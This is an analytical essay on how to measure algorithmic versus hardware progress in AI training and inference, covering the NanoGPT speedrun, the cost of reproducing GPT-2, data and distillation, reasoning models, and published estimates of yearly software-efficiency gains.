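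Steven Byrnes guesses that such changes have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. He says he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model, so his figure is best taken as a careful outsider's reading of other people's experiments. His estimate also leaves out methods that let models work with very long texts, which he thinks are important but can't quantify.

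The division of a training budget can matter as much as the design. Training takes about six operations for each *parameter*, one of the adjustable numbers in the model, and each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training text:

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

where *C* is compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. With 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train 100 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, or 25 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. From 2020 developers followed a scaling law from OpenAI that favoured large models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, whose demonstration model was called Chinchilla, showed that smaller models with more data did better for the same compute.

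People could benefit from this discovery by choosing different settings, without writing a new program. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. The discovery fits well with Moravec's expectation in 1976 that faster machines would let researchers find better methods by experiment. People with less compute probably could not have made this gain in skill.

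### The NanoGPT speedrun

Frontier companies rarely publish their training methods, so the most detailed public record of better training comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest Keller Jordan founded in 2024. Contestants train a small language model as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rules in Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* require an average loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and forbid changing the data. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Jordan chose the target to match researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The main contest limits the model to about 124 million active parameters.

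Karpathy's program took the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, 33 times faster than Karpathy's program on the same hardware and data.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examined how much of the improvement came from doing fewer operations and how much from doing them faster. The number of operations fell almost as much as the time taken. Gains that didn't reduce the number of operations were only about 1.1-fold over the contest, from 2024 to 2026, which leaves about 30-fold for better designs, optimizers and settings. Of these, changes to the network's architecture contributed the most.

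This looks like the opposite of the matrix example, where all of the gain came from implementation. Karpathy's program already called highly tuned routines, so most of the implementation gain had been made before the contest began. Gundlach tried to estimate that earlier gain by comparing the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Karpathy paid to reproduce it in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 and fewer operations for about 3, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better implementation. But the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four, so the true gain from implementation may be anywhere from nothing to quite large.

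Gundlach converts the 30-fold gain into about 1.6-fold a year. He spreads it over the seven years since 2019, although the contest has lasted only two, because Karpathy's program used roughly the 2019 design and contestants could draw on everything researchers had invented since. This is reasonable, but the resulting rate is not an observed trend, because it depends on how closely the 2024 starting point resembled 2019 practice. For 2019 to 2023, the rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while Gundlach's own experiments with published methods predict only 2.85-fold. He suspects contestants have overfitted their methods to the contest and his experiments missed some innovations.

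There is good evidence for the overfitting. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students at Yale tried dozens of published ideas before one of them set the record of 81.2 seconds. Several optimizers failed because they accumulate averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and a whole run takes fewer than that. Starting with shorter passages of text saved time on each step, but every change of length made the software recompile the program, which took more time than the shorter passages saved. Some of these ideas might still help in a run that lasted months, where a few seconds of compilation would not matter.

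In a Transformer, each unit called an attention head gathers information from other words and adds it to what the model has already computed about the current word. Some of that information is redundant because the model already has it. The change that worked lets each head subtract a learned fraction of the redundant part. It took about 15 lines of code and 36 extra parameters, and it let the students cut 30 of 1,440 training steps. Without the change, the shorter schedule missed the target loss. In their tests on a slightly different machine, the shorter schedule saved 1.64 seconds and the extra arithmetic added about 1.09, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds.

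Jordan himself says that some of the contest's innovations are unlikely to work on larger models. Gundlach finds similar but slightly smaller gains in a version of the contest with a larger model, though even that model has about 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Karpathy's nanochat project runs a related contest that tries to avoid this problem by accepting an improvement only if it works for models of several depths.

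The contest is also weak evidence for the value of any single method. Its best-known product is Jordan's optimizer, Muon. The fastest record with AdamW, the older standard, is about 31 minutes, but it dates from before most of the other improvements. As *modded nanogpt remixed* points out, these records don't show how fast a modern design would train with a well-tuned AdamW, so Muon's own share is unclear. Gundlach also had AI models estimate the operations and classify the innovations, with only spot checks by hand. His finding that implementation mattered little in these two years seems safe because the difference is so large, but the exact shares are less certain.

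### Gains that belong to both factors

The gain from shorter number formats depends on both the chip and the programmer. Byrnes would count it as hardware, since a chip's official peak speed already includes it and counting it as software too would double-count it. This works only if the hardware measure includes the gain. The 49 percent yearly growth in performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data excludes it, so anyone who uses that figure has to count the gain as software or omit it. Either classification is valid as long as the hardware and software figures follow the same one.

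Better implementation raises a similar problem. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and finds that the larger network manages only 40 percent. Its engineers get it back to 60. They might call this a 1.5-fold gain from software, but an outsider would see only that the company had more compute and used it as efficiently as before. Multiplying the growth in chips by the engineers' 1.5 would count the same gain twice.

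Measuring compute in FLOP also hides this work. When engineers raise the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, the run performs more FLOP in the same time on the same chips. This counts as more compute with no change in software if we measure in FLOP, but as purely a software gain if we measure in dollars or hours. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute therefore includes some gains from programming, and the 1.1-fold gain from the speedrun measures this kind of programming on fixed hardware.

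One can't expect such gains to keep compounding, because a chip cannot run above 100 percent of its peak speed and a number cannot have less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that optimization might improve a careless early implementation by a factor of 20, and one that engineers have worked on for months by perhaps a factor of 3. FlashAttention, which computes attention with less data movement, sped up some training runs about threefold by itself. Gundlach adds that many of these methods matter mainly because they make larger models possible, and a contest with a small model can't measure that.

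### Data and distillation

The speedrun fixes the data, so it cannot measure gains from better data, which may be the largest source of recent progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess that software efficiency had grown tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two networks don't look different enough to explain such a gain, so Ho found Millidge's argument plausible.

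The training data, on the other hand, has changed completely. Developers once used web text with little cleaning. They now filter and mix it carefully, add text written by other models, and choose data for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also buy data from companies such as Surge AI, which supplies data from human experts and has revenue of more than a billion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments for their models. Spending on this scale suggests that the data helps, but it doesn't show how much.

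Ho thinks the best evidence is *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, and *synthetic data*, text that a model writes for training. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the capability of BERT, the model it learned from, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. That is nominally a 33-fold gain in software efficiency.

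But this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training BERT took 1 unit of compute and training DistilBERT took another 0.03, a developer starting from nothing needs 1.03 units for both. Distillation saves training compute for a developer who already has the larger model or can use somebody else's, and the small model takes less compute every time it runs. It does not reduce the compute needed to train the first model of a given quality. Ho notes that distillation alone gives no access to capabilities beyond those of the best existing model. Distillation explains how followers catch up, and Byrnes thinks it explains most of the fall in the price of running a model of fixed quality, but it is a much weaker explanation of progress at the frontier.

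Ho has doubts about the data explanation, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast growth in software efficiency. In its favour, he observes that models improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew. Methods that help only at larger scale do not easily explain that improvement.

Gundlach accepts part of this case. Karpathy used fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, to match the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short passage. The original model probably used about 100 billion tokens. For the largest GPT-2, the reduction in tokens was three- to fourfold. Multiplying the speedrun's 30-fold gain by a tenfold gain from data would give a 300-fold gain in seven years, or a little over twofold a year.

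Gundlach argues that much of the tenfold gain has little to do with the quality of the text. OpenAI had about 11 billion tokens of data, so training on 100 billion meant repeating the same text about ten times, and a model learns less from the tenth pass over a page than from a new page. Training once on more text of the same quality would have saved OpenAI a good part of the compute. He estimates that quality alone, with the amount of data fixed, accounts for perhaps a two- to fourfold gain over the period. FineWeb-Edu may also resemble HellaSwag more than ordinary web text does, in which case part of the gain would disappear on another test.

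This is a good reply about GPT-2, but most of what Millidge and Ho have in mind came later. It says nothing about expert-written solutions or practice environments, and Gundlach himself finds the data explanation more convincing for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The choice of test matters a great deal here. Karpathy's nanochat model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of computing, some 600 times less than the original cost. Byrnes suggests that the total might break down as

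600 = 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8

for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better implementation and better data, in that order. The factors are guesses that he chose to fit a known total. Still, he is probably right that better data makes a larger difference on knowledge tasks than on predicting ordinary web text, since educational pages contain more of what those tasks test.

Whether better data counts as programming depends on how the developer gets it. Writing a filter to remove junk from web pages is clearly programming. Paying mathematicians to write out solutions is closer to spending, because the company is buying their expertise. Training on the output of a larger model reuses the compute that went into that model. Most estimates count all of this as "software", which is convenient when only a total needs explaining. For the two-factor claim, it is clearer to treat data as a third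 factor that overlaps with the other two, since "programming" would otherwise include purchases and earlier compute.

### Post-training and reasoning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, much of this training has gone into *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Developers give them many problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

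Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in August 2025 that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In Ho's later summary, the early reasoning models had an efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems), meaning that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times the training compute for the same score. Both tests have definite right answers, like the problems used in reasoning training, so the gain may well be smaller on tasks such as writing or giving advice. Companies also publish very little about the compute they use for post-training, so any such figure is rough.

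The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, provides a longer record. As of November 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The top two models in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164, so a year's progress at the faster rate is seven times the gap between them.

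The idea of reasoning explains only part of the extra 8 points a year. During the same period, companies bought far more chips and data, and used much of both for reasoning models. These models also use more compute for each question, because each word of working takes as much calculation as a word of the answer. A model that writes 5,000 words of working before a 100-word answer does about fifty times as much calculation as one that answers at once. Its higher score comes partly from better training and partly from this extra compute, which a comparison of training costs leaves out.

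Some results of post-training can't be measured as gains in efficiency. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance, so it is defined only if the old method could reach that performance with enough compute. No amount of extra training on text alone would enable a model to process a photograph. Byrnes puts image handling in this category, along with tools and training on human preferences, and doesn't try to give them a multiplier.

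## Measuring hardware and software gains on one scale

When researchers can state an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, they can put it on the same scale as cheaper chips and larger budgets. They call the combined quantity *effective compute*. For a training run,

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

The first two terms multiply to give ordinary compute. Software efficiency is a ratio, set to 1 for some reference method, so any figure for effective compute depends on the reference year. If a training run uses 10^25 FLOP and its methods are 100 times as efficient as those of 2020, its effective compute is 10^27 FLOP relative to 2020. A developer with only 2020 methods would need 10^27 FLOP to train an equally good model.

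Since effective compute is a product, the yearly growth rates of its three terms multiply too. Spending on frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and calculation per dollar 1.43-fold. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, which is at the low end of the published estimates, then

3.5 × 1.43 × 3 ≈ 15

and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. In powers of ten, the same sum reads

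0.54 + 0.16 + 0.48 = 1.18

If the software gain is tenfold instead of threefold, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and hardware and spending account for a much smaller share of the progress. The growth rates for hardware and spending are known fairly well, so most of the uncertainty comes from the software rate.

### The constant-factor assumption

The formula makes the substantial assumption that software efficiency can be treated as a single number. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of training compute, a fixed method traces a rising curve, because more compute gives better models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho describes a software improvement as a shift of this curve to the left. If the improvement multiplies software efficiency by *A*, every point moves left by log *A*, so the curve keeps its shape.

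Suppose an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to score 50 on some test and 10^24 to score 70. A new method with a fourfold gain needs 2.5 × 10^21 for the first score and 2.5 × 10^23 for the second, so one number describes the improvement at every scale. But if the new method saved fourfold on the small run and fortyfold on the large one, no single value of *A* would be right. Ho calls the single-number model oversimplified, and some of the most important improvements do save proportionally more on larger runs.

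The assumption causes little error when the two models being compared are of about the same quality, because then only one point on the curve matters. It causes more error when someone measures a gain on small models and applies it to a frontier run that uses a million times as much compute.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 is a useful example because the quality is fixed and the bills are public. In a note that Willison (2026) reprinted, Karpathy gives the original cost as 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each:

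32 × 168 × 8 = $43,008

In 2024 he matched GPT-2 for $672. By January 2026 it took him 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, which cost about $73. His new model scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. The cost fell 589-fold over seven years, from $43,008 to $73, or 2.5-fold a year.

To find the hardware share, we need to know how much calculation a dollar could rent at each date. In an appendix, Gundlach puts a TPU v3 device at 420 trillion FLOP per second for $8 an hour, and an H100 in 2024 at 1,979 trillion for $3.44 an hour. (A TPU device at that price held four chips, and the 420 trillion is their combined speed, though Karpathy calls the 32 TPUs "chips".) By these figures, a dollar bought 11 times as much calculation in 2024 as in 2019.

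That is too generous to the hardware. The 1,979 trillion is Nvidia's rating for sparse matrices, which includes the speedup from skipping zeros. For ordinary, dense matrices, the H100's rating on 16-bit numbers is half as high, about 989 trillion. Training of this kind uses dense matrices, and the TPU's rating includes no bonus for zeros, so the dense figure is the right one to compare. With it, the hardware gain to 2024 is only 5.5-fold:

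(989 / 3.44) / (420 / 8) ≈ 5.5

Karpathy's run of January 2026 cost about $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, the hardware gain is 6.3-fold with the dense rating and 12.6-fold with the sparse one. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware therefore accounts for about 29 percent of the fall in cost since 2019. Using the sparse rating would have wrongly put that share at 40 percent.

The rest, a factor of about 94, comes from software in the broad sense. Part of it is a reduction in the number of operations. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and probably trained on about 100 billion tokens, so by the rule of six operations per parameter and token it took

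6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 9 × 10^20 FLOP

Karpathy's 2024 version needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, 3.3 times less. Most of that reduction came from better text and fewer repetitions. His total saving by 2024 was 64-fold. After accounting for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, the remaining factor of 3.5 came from better use of the chip.

One can picture that factor as a change in how much of their peak speed the chips reached. The machines OpenAI rented could have done 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at peak speed, and training GPT-2 took about 11 percent of that. The $672 of H100 time could have delivered about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and Karpathy's run took 39 percent of that. Both percentages are believable, which is somewhat reassuring, but they come from the same figures as the factor of 3.5, so they don't check it independently.

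The 2026 run is harder to break down, but its length sets a limit. Eight H100s running for 3.04 hours can perform at most 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP on dense 16-bit numbers. Even if they had run at full speed throughout, the number of operations must have fallen more than tenfold since 2019. If they were as busy as in 2024, it fell about 27-fold. Under that assumption, the whole calculation looks like this:

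| Source of the saving | 2019 to 2024 | 2019 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More calculation per dollar | 5.5× | 6.3× |
| Fewer operations | 3.3× | 27× |
| Better use of the chip | 3.5× | 3.5× (assumed) |
| Total | 64× | 589× |

This agrees fairly well with Byrnes's guess that a factor of 6 came from hardware, 2.5 from better use of the chip, and 40 from algorithms and data together. The calculation cannot separate algorithms from data, because both let a developer reach the same score with fewer operations.

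The least certain number is the amount of training that GPT-2 received, because OpenAI did not publish how many passes the model made through its training text. Epoch AI's database gives 12 passes as the most credible value but about 20 as the average over the possibilities, and Gundlach used 10. He rejected 20 because, under the sparse rating, it would mean that engineers used their chips less efficiently in 2024 than in 2019. Under the dense rating, 20 passes would mean about 7 times fewer operations and a 1.6-fold gain from better use of the chip, which is possible. The 3.3 and the 3.5 in the first column are therefore uncertain, but their product, about 12, doesn't depend on the number of passes.

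The prices are also rental prices, so they reflect any profit Google made in 2019 and any reduction in profit margins from competition among cloud companies by 2024. The H100 dates from 2022, so a newer chip might have made the hardware share of the 2026 figure larger.

The factor of 6.3 over seven years is 1.30-fold a year, and the factor of 94 is 1.9-fold a year. The second rate is a fair estimate of software progress for very small models that predict text and answer simple questions. It may be an overestimate, because GPT-2 was a research project not tuned for low cost, whereas Karpathy and his contributors knew the target score and worked to reach it cheaply. For frontier models, researchers can't retrain the old system with new methods and compare the costs, so they must infer the gain from models that companies have released.

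### Following a fixed score

One way to measure software gains is to choose a level of performance and see how much compute later models needed to reach it. If one model reached the level with 10^24 FLOP at the start of 2023, and another with 10^23 at the start of 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. With several models, researchers plot the logarithm of compute against the release date and fit a line. Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

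Researchers can also hold compute fixed and see how much performance has improved. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert the difference into compute, and found a gain equivalent to multiplying compute by two to five each year.

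Both versions need a test that is neither too hard for the early models nor too easy for the late ones, and few tests stay useful for more than a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

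where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They then fitted all the capabilities and difficulties at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared this way if other models link their tests. The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On this scale, GPT-4 of March 2023 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

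Ho and his co-authors sorted models into bands 0.3 units wide on this scale and, within each band, followed the models that set new lows for training compute. The gains ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They depended heavily on the choice of band. The gain was 300-fold a year for models between 1.3 and 1.6 but tenfold for those between 1.4 and 1.7. This difference must come from having so few models in each band, since software did not improve thirty times faster for slightly weaker models. The paper treats these figures only as a rough check.

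When they held compute fixed instead, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4.

The method fails worst when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year, which is obviously far more than the field improved. The gap arose because OpenAI and xAI chose to train their models differently, but the calculation treats it as a month of progress across the field.

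### Fitting a statistical model

The other approach uses all the models at once. Researchers write down an equation that connects capability, compute and time, and choose the constants that fit the data best. In the Rosetta Stone paper it is

*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the software. This equation contains the constant-factor assumption, since a better method raises *b* and leaves *k* alone. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the old level of capability with exp(Δ*b* / *k*) times less compute.

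The difficulty lies in finding *k*. Over the years, developers used more compute and also improved their methods, so the two rose together and a simple fit can't easily tell them apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within families of models that a company had trained in several sizes by the same recipe. Any difference in capability within a family should come from compute alone. They had enough data for three generations of Llama, Meta's open models, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Hence

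exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

Since *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, modest errors in it have large effects on the estimated gain. Llama 2 gave *k* = 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gave *k* = 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A low *k* means that extra compute did little, so better software must account for more of the observed improvement. With statistical errors included, estimates from the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Each family has only four models, so the sixfold estimate depends on a slope fitted to twelve models from one company.

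The paper also fitted *k* to every model with a compute estimate, whatever its recipe. This gave *k* = 0.22 and a gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 6.5. The interval is narrower because this fit uses far more data, but the estimated gain is probably too low. Later models had both more compute and better software, so fitting a line through all of them attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from software.

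An earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors (2024) is also flawed because it models software quality as a function of the date alone. This treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given time, which Ho now says is "clearly false". If the most skilled laboratories also have the largest budgets, the model will attribute some of their skill to compute, and software progress will look too slow. If skilled laboratories are more common among the later models in the data, their advantage will look like progress over time, and software progress will look too fast. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated software progress, raised what Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", arguing that correcting for this might reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

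### The published estimates

Ho's summary for Epoch AI collects the main results, including those from the 2024 paper, a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, and a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The 2024 figure is now mainly of historical interest, though many forecasts still use it.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors, 2024 | Statistical model and fixed scores | 3× | 1.5 to 64× (95%) |
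| Scher, 2025 | Fixed scores | 16× median, 20× best guess | 2 to 200× (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1 to 50× across families |
| The same paper | Fixed scores | 10× median | 2 to 400× across bands |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2 to 40× (95%) |
| Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement | 10× | 2 to 50× (80%) |

Some of the intervals are statistical, some are ranges over different subsets of the data, and the last is one informed person's opinion, which he says might change for trivial reasons. The interval for the 2024 paper's estimate comes from a later fit to updated data and is wider than the one originally published.

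An average of the column would be unreliable because differences in the yearly gain compound. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain multiplies software efficiency by 243, and a tenfold gain multiplies it by 100,000. Ho thinks the agreement of several methods on "several times per year" is unlikely to be a coincidence. That is probably right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the estimates use records of much the same public models and Ho contributed to four of the six rows. Errors in the compute figures for those models would bias every method in the same direction.

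His guess is higher than most of the statistical estimates partly because it includes post-training, which the others measure poorly or not at all. He knows of one published yearly figure for post-training alone, a threefold gain that Anthropic used in its safety policy. Combined with a threefold gain from the rest of training, that would make a ninefold gain a year, close to his guess of tenfold. But Anthropic called its figure an informal estimate and didn't explain how it got it, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to make a better one.

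### What the developers disclosed in late 2026

Companies rarely say how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as the size of data centres and the length of training runs. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most outsiders had overestimated the compute behind the Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese technology news report, he said that most of the models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some far less, and that a large part of recent progress came from better algorithms.

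If outsiders overestimate the compute used for newer models, they underestimate software progress. Suppose researchers estimate compute correctly for a 2023 model but overestimate it fivefold for its 2026 successor. They will understate the software gain by a factor of five over three years, or 1.7 a year, so a true gain of fivefold a year will look like threefold. McCandlish also thought Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors, though he couldn't see their data. If he is right, this is another reason not to treat all laboratories as equally skilled. An upper limit for "most models" is still too vague for anyone to recalculate the rates in the table.

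Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally better at real work, which inflates estimates of software progress. Ho expects the effect to be modest because models generalize to some extent, but he couldn't quantify it.

Pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before any post-training, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't reach a limit after a year or two. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the loss of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

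This does not mean that software progress became seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and the losses alone don't show how much each contributed. Nobody knows how much loss would remain with unlimited compute. As models approach that level, the same reduction in loss could take a much larger gain in effective compute than before.

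Loss also misses much of what software has achieved since 2024. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports them:

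| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite a clearly better loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

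These comparisons are useful because they hold pretraining roughly constant and show the effect of post-training. A yearly rate measured by loss would have shown almost no software gain from GPT-4o to o3. But the comparisons can't provide the missing rate for post-training. Converting the 22 points into a compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much compute the reinforcement learning took, and how many points the same compute would have added if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining.

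The yearly rate may also have changed. In an 11-week investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that capability scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

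Suppose that compute grew fivefold a year throughout and that software efficiency had been growing threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, then capability growth at 1.9 times the old pace requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 170, each year. With compute still growing fivefold, software efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold a year. The ends of METR's interval would give about 12-fold and 390-fold.

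A gain of 34-fold a year is hard to believe, and there are other explanations. Developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, or added post-training compute that the fivefold figure leaves out. The old growth rates may also not apply to Anthropic. Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Still, the direction agrees with McCandlish's statement. Any estimate that fits one constant rate to data from 2020 to 2025 may be too low for 2026.

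### The falling price of running models

Users of AI notice the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, and that cost has also fallen fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated what it would have cost to run whole benchmarks at each date. They fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · (performance) + β₂ · (time)

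to the data for each benchmark. They measured performance by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions answered correctly, so that going from 75 to 90 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 75. The coefficient β₂ then gives the change in price over time for models that perform equally well. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a sensible buyer would ignore the others.

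The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. This is the price of running the whole benchmark, which matters because recent models write far more text. If a reasoning model's price per token is a fifth of an older model's but it writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. Earlier work compared prices per token and found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. The five- to tenfold estimate is lower partly because it uses a different method.

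Part of the decline comes from competition rather than technology. A company with a unique product can charge well above its costs until a rival appears. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and his co-authors looked separately at open-weight models, which any company may download and sell access to, so profit margins should be thin. They then divided the decline by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. If calculation per dollar improves by about 1.45-fold a year, algorithms and hardware together account for a 4.4-fold yearly fall, and competition must account for the remaining factor of 1.1 to 2.3.

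The threefold figure depends on the assumption that sellers of open models earn small, steady margins. Rates of improvement also varied widely. On GPQA, the price of the highest band of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixtures of experts may have helped the stronger models more. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they had only 21 prices from 19 models, and the uncertainty was so large that the data were consistent with no progress.

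Multiplying this threefold gain by the gains in training would count some improvements twice. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter and token, a third of what training takes. If a new design reaches the same performance with half the parameters, training and running each take half the compute, and the improvement appears in both estimates. In other cases, developers use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. They may train a small model on far more text than would minimize training compute, because they will run it billions of times. The measured efficiency of training then gets worse.

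Although prices fell, the cost of running SWE-bench Verified on a typical new model stayed about the same over the period, and the cost of running GPQA rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. For some models, one run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

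## Dividing the credit between two factors that multiply

Once growth rates for hardware, spending and software are available, it is tempting to say what share of AI progress each of them caused. The answer often takes a form like "half of the progress was due to hardware", which can mean at least four things:

- Better hardware with the old programs would have produced half of the gain.
- Without better hardware, the gain would have been half as large.
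- Hardware supplied half of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms.
- Half of the differences among today's AI systems go with differences in their compute.

These can all have different answers for the same history, and published estimates don't all use the same meaning.

Hardware and software combine like the width and length of a rectangle. If a field is 2 metres wide and 3 metres long, its area is 6 square metres, and it makes no sense to ask how many of the six come from the width, because there would be no area without both dimensions. Likewise, neither a program nor a machine does anything useful without the other.

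Growth in the field's area is easier to divide. Suppose the width doubles from 2 to 4 metres and the length quadruples from 3 to 12, so that the area rises from 6 to 48 square metres. Widening alone would have added 6 square metres, and lengthening alone would have added 18. The remaining 18 are a corner piece that exists only because both sides grew. The corner is added with whichever change comes second, so width gets 14 percent of the gain if we widen the field first and 57 percent if we lengthen it first.

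Logarithms divide the credit the same way whichever factor is counted first. If a rectangle's width doubles and its height quadruples, its area grows eightfold, and width gets log 2 / log 8, or one third, of the credit. Doubling the width always doubles the area, but whether a better program multiplies performance by the same amount on every machine is an empirical question.

### Lewontin's argument

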